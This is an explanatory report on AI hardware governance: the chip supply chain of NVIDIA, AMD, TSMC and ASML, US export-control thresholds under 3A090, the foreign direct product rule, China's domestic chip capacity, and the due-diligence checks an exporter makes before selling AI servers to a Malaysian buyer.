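# What Chipmakers Must Do in AI Hardware Governance: NVIDIA, AMD, TSMC, ASML and Their Peers

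## Which companies make AI chips, and why do governments regulate AI through them?

AI chips are processors that companies build or use mainly to train and run AI models in data centers. No single company makes one from start to finish. Chip designers such as the American firms NVIDIA and AMD design the circuits. Foundries, above all Taiwan's TSMC, make chips to other companies' designs, using machines from toolmakers such as ASML of the Netherlands. At several of these steps, between one and three firms do nearly all of the world's work, and governments that want to influence who gets advanced AI computing have focused their rules on those firms.

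Most of the rules are export controls, and the American ones reach furthest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. For some goods and destinations, the EAR require a license, which is government permission for a particular export, re-export or transfer. Whether an AI chip needs a license depends mostly on how powerful it is and where it is going. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorized user or place, such as a server licensed for a firm in Singapore that ends up in Shenzhen.

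### From the drawing to the data center

NVIDIA's B300 chip sells for roughly $40,000. It joins two logic dies, the large pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data quickly. NVIDIA designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it. It controls the circuitry, the low-level software and its choice of customers, so a feature that reported a chip's location or limited its use would have to start with NVIDIA. AMD works the same way.

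Some cloud companies design chips for themselves. According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI computing exists and who owns it, Google sets the overall architecture of its chip, the TPU, while the American company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon designs its Trainium chips with help from Marvell and Alchip. Google and Amazon run most of these chips in their own data centers, so the company that designed a chip can usually see nearly everything that happens to it. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing than anyone else at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

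Engineers at all these companies design their circuits with software from a few suppliers, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. These suppliers know who their customers are, but they usually know much less about the chips those customers are designing.

The finished layout goes to a foundry (TSMC for the B300), which prints it onto silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dozens of usable dies. Samsung is the main alternative to TSMC. A foundry holds the complete layout, so it can tell a large AI die from a phone chip, but it cannot tell from the layout who will end up with the product. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, the leading AI chip of China's Huawei in 2025, found logic dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

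Lithography machines print the layout by using light to transfer a pattern from a mask onto the wafer. Foundries use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light for most layers and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest ones. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that only ASML has ever developed a commercial EUV machine. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. ASML also maintains and upgrades machines after selling them, so it learns a good deal about where they are and how they run, though not whose chips they print.

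Memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts memory and logic side by side on a layer of dense wiring, a packaging step called CoWoS that virtually all high-end AI chips go through. The chip ships about eight weeks later, often to somebody other than its eventual user. Epoch AI cites an estimate that complete servers from NVIDIA made up only a fifth of its data center revenue in 2023; companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled many of the other servers. The server maker then knows the delivery address, but NVIDIA may not unless it asks. Only the data center operator can see who is using the chips from day to day.

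The market shares below come from Epoch AI and the market-research firm Counterpoint Research, including its separate memory count, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. The lithography shares come from Low and colleagues and from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Chip generations are labeled in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer, denser chips. Designers do not report comparable sales, so the AI chip row instead shows the share of the world's HBM that goes into NVIDIA's products.

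| Step | Share | Share of what | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | NVIDIA 52% | World HBM output consumed (a modeling assumption) | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC about 90% (range 85–95%) | World capacity for logic wafers at 5 nm and below | 2024–2025 | Epoch AI |
| All contract fabrication | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% | Pure-play foundry market, old and new generations together | Q3 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
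| EUV machines | ASML 100% | World EUV market (ASML shipped 48 machines) | 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML 98.7% | World market for the most capable kind of DUV machine | Published June 2026 | Low and colleagues |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | World HBM market | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| AI computing in use | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | Computing power of AI chips owned worldwide | Q4 2025 | Epoch AI |

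TSMC's share depends heavily on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects it to reach only 44% in 2026 on a broader measure that also counts companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips. The 90% figure is the relevant one for AI because the leading AI chips come from those newest production lines.

Some steps in chip production are more specific to AI than others. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The rest of the dies went into phones, laptops and other products. A rule on HBM or advanced packaging therefore affects AI chips almost exclusively, while a rule on advanced wafers also affects many customers outside AI.

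### The argument for governing computing power

The standard argument for regulating AI through hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) and rests on four properties of computing power. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips in a big data center that draws a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can keep a physical chip from someone, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. A small number of firms also dominate its supply chain. Together, these properties let governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce limits.

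Of these properties, concentration has the strongest support from two more years of evidence. TSMC's share of the foundry market rose from 71% to 75% between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. SK hynix lost HBM market share to Samsung over roughly the same period, but the same three firms still held the market.

Outside observers can find data centers more reliably than they can count the chips inside them. Using satellite data and Amazon's own statements, Epoch AI placed about a million Trainium2 chips in two Amazon campuses at the end of 2025. It had first estimated a total stock of 2.5 million from such evidence, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. The estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed figure, even though nobody was trying to hide the chips.

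Quantifiability has the same problem. A single chip is easy to measure, but companies do not consistently disclose exactly how many they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of two. Estimates differ more for Huawei's 2025 output, which the US Commerce Department put at 200,000 chips and the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis projected at about 800,000. The official figure may cover only chips with no foreign parts, which would explain much of the gap, but a control policy based on one number would look quite different from one based on the other.

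How chips compare also depends on the measure. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has less than a sixth of the B300's peak arithmetic speed. But per dollar, the version with faster memory may move data to and from memory as quickly as the B300, and that matters most for some AI work.

How easily governments can keep hardware out of a country seems to depend a good deal on its size and complexity. According to Low and colleagues, Washington persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to stop ASML from selling one of its EUV machines to a Chinese buyer, and export controls have kept all such machines out of China since. Memory stacks are harder to keep out. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign ones before US controls on them took effect in December 2024, and smugglers have brought in others since. Developers can also use chips without possessing them, by connecting to a distant data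 center over a network, which is known as remote access.

More efficient algorithms also weaken the case for regulating AI through chips, though they don't affect any of the four properties. Suppose the computing needed for a given result halves every year. A developer with one-sixteenth of the leader's chips can then match the leader's present result in four years, so restricting its access to chips only delays it. But the leader benefits from the same improvements. Epoch AI notes that methods that let Huawei manage with slower memory would also ease NVIDIA's memory shortage. Better algorithms therefore erode a government's power to deny any fixed capability, but do much less to reduce the relative advantage of whoever holds more chips. Developers also still need good hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek, well known for its efficient training methods, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's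 chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA.

### How much China can make for itself

Controlling a few companies is less effective if the target country can build the whole supply chain at home. Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry, are the main test of whether China can. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while NVIDIA will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have the computing power of 880,000 NVIDIA H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. NVIDIA's will match 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of NVIDIA's.

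Even that output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, 430,000 use stockpiled HBM and stacks smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 more depend on smuggled HBM. Fabrication is no longer the tightest constraint. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000.

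For now, the three HBM makers have the most leverage over Huawei's output, but that leverage should weaken. China's main memory company, CXMT, raised its share of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built, from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects NVIDIA's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, so by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips would hold it back almost as much as the memory shortage. The chips are weaker partly because SMIC, without EUV machines, can fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC. Some of the leverage should therefore pass from the memory makers to ASML.

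Low and colleagues use ASML's own history to estimate how long its position can last. They forecast that Chinese machines will reach large-scale commercial use around the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. News since then has not clearly overturned this forecast. China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*), but it makes about five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). In October the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version within three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade, and some suspected that the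 announcement was partly meant to persuade Washington that controls are futile.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was more bullish, predicting in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Low and colleagues reply that "pre-commercial" is a broad term, since ASML's own EUV machines could have been called that from 2006 until 2019.

Even with a persistent gap, China could make many AI chips. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what NVIDIA may produce in 2028, but it would roughly match the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide up to January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that total at just over 15 million H100-equivalents. Controls on chipmakers look able to preserve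 a large relative lead through this decade, but not to keep China from ever having the amount of computing power that today's leading models required.

### What concentration costs governments

A government that can regulate the whole industry through a handful of firms also depends on those firms. It can hardly shut TSMC out of the market when no other manufacturer could take most of the orders. Location adds to this dependence, because virtually all production on the process family used for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, including the B300, takes place in Taiwan, according to Wccftech, although a plant in Arizona is expected to add volume. Governments have responded by subsidizing domestic factories, so the same officials may be trying to attract a company while regulating it.

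Governments also need the companies for information, because the firms know their sales and customers, while officials mostly have to ask. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 says the company shares market developments with governments "to foster understanding of potential impacts of current and future measures". This is lobbying, but it also provides expertise that a ministry would struggle to replace.

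The companies have a financial reason to use this position. Chips that NVIDIA designed for China made up around 15% of its AI chip sales while exporting them was legal. In the third quarter of 2026, demand for advanced fabrication and packaging still exceeded supply, according to Counterpoint Research, so companies can probably sell the chips they cannot send to China to other buyers. This shortage weakens the usual complaint that export controls destroy revenue and, with it, research budgets. It does not weaken the longer-term complaint that controls give Chinese rivals a protected home market.

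China also controls chokepoints in the supply chain. In 2025 it restricted exports of certain rare earth elements, which ASML needs for magnets in its machines. It then suspended those limits until November 10, 2026 under a trade agreement with the United States. Under the same agreement, the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Chipmakers' obligations can therefore change suddenly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

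### Four kinds of obligation

People can mean different things when they say a chipmaker "must" do something. Suppose a server maker orders 2,000 AI chips for a startup in a country where the sale needs no license, and the startup cannot say which data center will house them.

A legal duty binds every seller, whether or not it has agreed to anything, and the state can punish a breach. Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a chip designer may not go ahead with a sale if it knows the chips will be sent on to China without a required license. The designer counts as knowing this if it is aware that it is highly probable, so it can't defend itself by saying it ignored the signs.

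License conditions bind only the company that receives the license. If this sale had needed a license, BIS could have approved it with conditions, such as a yearly inspection of the site. A company that breaks a condition violates the EAR, but a competitor with a different license, or none, may not face the same requirement.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that the law doesn't require. For example, a chip designer might promise to confirm the address of every large installation before shipping. The company can usually withdraw the promise, and outsiders may be unable to check whether it is being kept. Some statements sound like commitments but add nothing to a company's legal duties. ASML, for instance, says that it is committed to complying with export control law, which it must do anyway, and that it aims to sell customers the systems those controls don't restrict.

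Moral responsibilities are those that do not come from a law, a license or a company's own promises. For example, a chip designer can ask whether it should ship 2,000 powerful chips to a buyer who cannot say where they will go, even if the sale is legal, no license applies and the designer has promised nothing. Some argue that these companies' leverage gives them such responsibilities. Others answer that governments should decide who may have a legal product, and that a company that makes this decision itself is making foreign policy without a mandate.

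## Which chips are controlled, and how does US law reach foreign companies?

A chip designer has to classify its chip to know whether a sale needs a US license. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of sensitive item a code. AI chips come under 3A090. Computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090, so a server's status depends on the chips inside it. Some powerful chips have their main entry elsewhere on the list, for example because they also handle encryption. In 2023 BIS added a paragraph ending in "z" to nine such entries so that exporters could identify these chips and treat them like other AI chips.

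### From the data sheet to the control number

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip does per second with how long the numbers in each operation are:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that created 3A090, gives the example of a chip that reaches a score of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length stops a designer from lowering the score by quoting a different format. The designer must use the format with the highest score and the highest speed it advertises. The score counts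 only "dense" operations, which leaves out the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. (Only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area.) The thresholds date from October 2023:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
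| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip needs to match only one row. If its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers, only the first row applies.

NVIDIA's H200 does about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the top threshold. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, does about 148 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,370. That is just below 2,400, so the first and third rows don't apply. Both chips use a die of about 814 square millimeters, which gives the H20 a density of 2.9. That is below 3.2, so the other two rows don't apply either.

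Without the density test, a designer could get around the TPP limit by selling smaller chips. A quarter of an H200 would have a TPP of about 4,000, below 4,800, and a buyer could purchase four. But each chip's density would still be about 19, far above 5.92. To lower the density, a designer has to spread the same computing power over more silicon, which costs money. To stay below a density of 3.2, a chip with the H20's TPP needs at least 740 square millimeters of silicon, which is close to the largest single die that lithography machines can print.

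### How NVIDIA designed chips to the limits

The 2022 rule had a different second test. It covered a chip only if the chip scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's leading chip of 2020, the A100, scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600, so BIS had set both limits at or just below an existing product's figures. NVIDIA responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same to the newer H100 to make the H800. The table uses NVIDIA's published specifications.

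| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Covered by 2022 rule? | Covered by 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |

Chinese companies could therefore buy chips with the full arithmetic speed of an H100 for most of 2023. Slower links between chips make it harder to train one model across thousands of them, but engineers can partly work around that.

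In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion and added density, a change that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as a response to such workarounds. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* reported NVIDIA's confirmation that the A800 and H800 would need licenses. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, would need one too. Its TPP was above 4,800, but the 2022 rule had not covered it because it had no fast link to other chips.

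NVIDIA then responded with the H20. Link speed no longer counted, so NVIDIA restored it to 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the chip 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than the original H100 had, because neither TPP nor density depends on memory. When a trained model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating, so the H20 was good for running large models, though poor for training them.

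In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA directly that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, leaving BIS's thresholds unchanged. It has since allowed some sales with conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then added a limit on memory bandwidth. According to the law firm Pillsbury, applications to sell a chip to China now get case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA had designed a chip to fit the limits in 2022, but this time BIS set the limits to fit chips already on sale, including AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

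### Do fixed thresholds work?

Critics say fixed thresholds go out of date. NVIDIA's B300 scores about 60,000, more than twelve times the 4,800 threshold, which has not changed since 2022. As ordinary hardware improves, a fixed threshold also covers more products that have little to do with military AI, such as the RTX 4090. BIS softened this effect in 2023. For powerful consumer chips and the weaker data center chips in 3A090.b, an exporter can often notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a license.

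China's own chips have also passed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the average Huawei AI chip made in 2026 has about 59% of an H100's computing power, which implies a TPP of roughly 9,300. Chips at the threshold are about half as powerful, but importing them would still add to China's supply because Huawei's total output is small next to NVIDIA's. The threshold therefore still makes sense if the goal is to limit China's total computing power, but it makes much less sense if the goal is to deny China a particular kind of chip.

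The other common complaint is that designers know exactly what to build when a limit is published. This is true, but the harm depends on what the limit measures. NVIDIA met the 2022 rule by cutting the A100's link speed by a third and changing nothing else. The 2023 rule led it to cut the H200's arithmetic speed by 85%, but the rule's weakness was that it did not limit memory.

BIS could decide chip by chip, as it did with the H20, instead of publishing a numerical threshold. Companies might then not find out that a chip is controlled until they had spent heavily on its design. Many already found the published rules hard to follow. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which answers public comments on the 2022 rule, cites one commenter who said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. Others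 asked for more time before new rules took effect, and BIS replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

A numerical threshold therefore seems well justified as long as BIS updates it quickly. Its record is mixed. BIS took a year to restrict the A800, and it restricted the H20 about a year and a half after the October 2023 rule.

### The control on memory

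In December 2024, BIS extended 3A090 from processors to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used alongside them. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) as one of several rules the Biden administration issued in its final weeks.

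The new paragraph, 3A090.c, sets its threshold by a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Exporters need a license to ship a stack to China if that density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimeters, so its density is more than 7. The threshold is low enough to cover every kind of HBM in production at the time.

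The HBM control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, which left a considerable gap because China was short of memory. BIS judges the combined product as a processor, by its TPP and density. SK hynix therefore needed a license to send loose HBM stacks to a Chinese chip designer, while NVIDIA could keep selling China the H20, with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached, until April 2025.

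### How the rules bind a foundry in Taiwan

Most of what SK hynix and TSMC make never enters the United States. American law still applies to many of their products because the companies make them with American technology.

The legal device is the foreign direct product rule. Under the version that BIS wrote for AI chips in 2022, the exporter has to work through three steps:

1. It checks whether the item is a direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a factory whose major equipment is. One important machine is enough. Advanced foundries use American machines for steps such as depositing and etching thin layers, and most designers use American software for the layout.
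2. It checks whether the item meets the limits in 3A090 or 4A090.
3. It checks the destination. In 2022, the item had to be going to China, or into a computer going there, and the exporter had to know this, in the EAR's broad sense of knowing.

If the answer to each question is yes, the item is subject to the EAR, just as if it were made in the United States. TSMC then needs a BIS license to ship the chip to China, even if the designer, the buyer and the factory are all outside the United States.

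A chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after it is built into a server. If a Taiwanese company lawfully buys H200s without a license, builds them into servers and gets an order from Shanghai, it needs a license to fill that order. BIS has published a model certificate that suppliers along the chain can use to tell their customers whether a product is subject to the EAR.

The 2022 rule also covers chip designs leaving China. A Chinese company that uses American software to design a chip meeting the 3A090 limits needs a license to send the production files to a foundry abroad. A foundry that works on files sent without a license can also break US law, so BIS suggested that recipients check for one first.

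BIS applies an even wider rule to 28 Chinese organizations, including the AI company SenseTime and several national supercomputing centers. They were already on its Entity List of organizations subject to extra license requirements. In 2022, BIS extended those requirements for the 28 to many foreign-made items, including chips far below the 3A090 thresholds.

The de minimis rule, an older route to jurisdiction, makes a foreign-made product subject to the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for China. Suppose a server built in Taiwan is worth $400,000. If it contains $300,000 of American-made AI chips, the share is 75% and the EAR apply. If it contains $80,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20% and the de minimis rule doesn't cover it. The foreign direct product rule still may, because a chip fabricated in Taiwan can be a product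 of American technology without being an American part.

A company supplying certain data centers for Chinese customers cannot rely on the de minimis rule. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule's new control applies to covered American items even when they are built into a foreign product, however small their share of it.

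Foreign manufacturers have objected to this reach. Some told BIS that they often could not know whether a part would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that many companies would break the rules unknowingly. BIS accepted that the burden had grown, but answered that each rule is a series of questions and that a single "no" usually ends the inquiry.

Another commenter warned that foreign companies would stop using American technology to escape the rules. BIS refused to narrow the rules, though it said it was watching for such a shift. The warning seems more serious for ordinary components than for advanced AI chips. A manufacturer can replace an American sensor fairly easily, but a leading foundry would struggle to replace its American machines.

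### Where the buyer is and who owns it

Not every sale of an item subject to the EAR needs a license. An H200 made in Taiwan can be sold to a German company in Frankfurt without one, but the sale needs a license if the buyer is the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company.

BIS looks at the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination. Since November 2023, it has required a license for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. If BIS looked only at the destination, a Chinese cloud company could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and have the chips delivered there.

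Whether a chip needs a license also depends on where it is going. The 2022 rule applied to China, and in 2023 BIS extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly because chips might pass through them on the way to China. BIS set a presumption of approval for most of these countries and a presumption of denial for China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. The presumption of denial also applied to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, wherever they operated.

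The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. In Malaysia, for example, a local cloud company needs a license because of its location, and a Chinese subsidiary also needs one because of its parent, but an American company that qualifies for the exemption does not.

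### The AI Diffusion Rule and what survived it

Between the 2023 and 2026 versions of this map, the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to the whole world. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out the plan on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Advanced AI chips would need authorization almost everywhere, with broad exceptions for close US allies and small orders.

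Most other countries would get a fixed allocation of chips. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its allocation and deny applications after that. Large cloud companies could obtain a single authorization to build abroad, but would have to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. The rule also controlled, for the first time, the weights (learned parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models, starting with those trained using at least 10^26 operations.

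Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one.

The replacement took 18 months. Until then, the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations but BIS declined to enforce it, and companies had to guess which older requirements still applied. Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release announcing the change was legally a rule. Some exporters also doubted whether the headquarters test still applied, and BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 confirming that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements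 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as a direct response to industry confusion.

The November 2026 rule formally repealed the country allocations, the model weight controls and most of the exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept two provisions that matter to chipmakers.

A license exception for manufacturing lets companies move controlled chips between countries for development, production and storage without a license for each shipment, as long as none goes to an arms-embargoed country. A designer that has its chips made in Taiwan and tested in Malaysia depends on this exception, especially now that shipping controlled chips to Malaysia requires a license.

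In 2022, the foreign direct product rule for AI chips applied only to items bound for China, and in 2023 BIS added the other listed countries. Now a chip that meets the first two steps is subject to the EAR wherever it is going. The German company in Frankfurt still needs no license to receive its H200s, but it may need one to resell them.

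## What must NVIDIA and AMD find out before they sell a chip?

Suppose that in December 2026 a new company in Malaysia orders 250 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B300 chips. It plans to rent out their computing power. A Taiwanese server maker will build and ship the servers, so it needs 2,000 chips from NVIDIA, worth about $80 million. Before the servers leave Taiwan, someone has to classify them, check the destination, find out who owns the buyer and who will use the chips for what, and clear up anything suspicious. The legal steps would be the same for AMD chips.

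The B300 is easy to classify because it is far above the TPP threshold. The chip falls under 3A090.a and the server under 4A090.a.

### Where are the chips going?

This order needs a license because Malaysia is one of the five countries that the November 2026 rule added. Before that rule, the order would have needed one only if the buyer failed the headquarters test, for example because it had a Chinese parent company. Morrison Foerster explains that the exemption for American companies and their subsidiaries depends on a report from whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. So if an American cloud company owned the Malaysian buyer, the server maker could ship without a license but would have to report the shipment.

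The seller must find out where the chips will be delivered, which may not be where the invoice goes. Customers often have invoices sent to Singapore for hardware that ships elsewhere. Servers billed to Singapore may need no license if they are delivered to Frankfurt, but delivery to Singapore usually requires one, even if the invoice goes to Frankfurt. NVIDIA reports its revenue by billing address, so high reported revenue from Singapore is weak evidence that many chips are there or that anyone is smuggling them.

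The United Arab Emirates has a different system. In July 2026 BIS relaxed its controls on the country through a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). AI chips going there still need a license by default, but the rule names buyers that can receive them without one:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies or government contractors.
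- The Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects them to become American companies by then or to apply again.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The company that receives the chips and everyone who will use them must be on the list, but a reseller in the middle does not have to be. Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

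So an American cloud company that isn't one of those eight can receive chips in Malaysia without a license, if the exporter reports the sale, but needs a license in the UAE. The UAE list is easier for sellers to use because they can look up a name instead of tracing a chain of ownership. It also favors companies the US government already knows.

### Who owns the buyer?

The Malaysian order needs a license whoever owns the buyer, but ownership affects whether BIS will grant it. Suppose a holding company in Singapore owns the buyer and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The ultimate parent is then Chinese, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial. If the exporter traces ownership only as far as the Singapore company, it will describe the sale wrongly in its application.

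The exporter must also screen everyone in the transaction against the Entity List and similar lists of restricted parties. Searching for names misses the subsidiaries of listed companies. A 2025 rule would cover many of these subsidiaries by restricting companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS has extended the rule's suspension to January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The restrictions now generally apply only to the listed companies themselves, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

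The suspension matters less for AI chips than for ordinary goods, because the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The suspension still leaves a gap where a listed company is headquartered outside the embargoed countries, or where several listed shareholders together own half of a buyer but none is its parent.

Smaller stakes matter too. BIS requires chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or an embargoed country in order to comply with the November 2026 rule's new control on remote access. A 20% Chinese shareholder wouldn't make our Malaysian buyer a Chinese company, but the exporter would have to find out about the stake and consider what influence it gave the shareholder.

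Checking ownership takes more than a database search. The law firm Paul Weiss notes in *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* that BIS itself called the government's screening tool inadequate for this under the 2025 rule. The firm suggests that companies analyze the ownership of resellers, distributors and integrators as well as end users.

### What will the buyer do with them?

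The Malaysian company plans to rent out the chips, so the exporter has to ask who the tenants will be. A second license requirement applies anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. If the buyer says all its tenants will be Malaysian banks, the exporter has to decide whether to believe it.

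BIS publishes lists of red flags, or signs that a buyer may be hiding something. The older ones, in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, apply to any export. They include a buyer who is reluctant to say what a product is for, or who turns down the installation and maintenance it would normally need. In May 2025 BIS published a list for AI chips, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). One red flag is a customer that received no advanced chips before the controls of October 2022. Another is a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the hardware it is ordering. The guidance also recommends checks, such as when the customer was incorporated and who owns it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), the list is illustrative and complements the older guidance, so a buyer can match none of the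 examples and still warrant suspicion.

The power check is useful because the exporter can do it with simple arithmetic. A server with eight B300s draws around 14 kilowatts, so 250 of them need about 3.5 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's electricity contract is for one megawatt, that is enough for about 70 servers, and the exporter has to ask what will happen to the other 180.

The buyer may have an innocent explanation, such as a second site or a contract for more power that starts in March. The exporter should ask for documents and check them with someone other than the buyer, such as the utility. Under BIS's guidance, the exporter may go ahead if the explanation holds up. Otherwise it should either drop the sale or give BIS all the information and let BIS decide.

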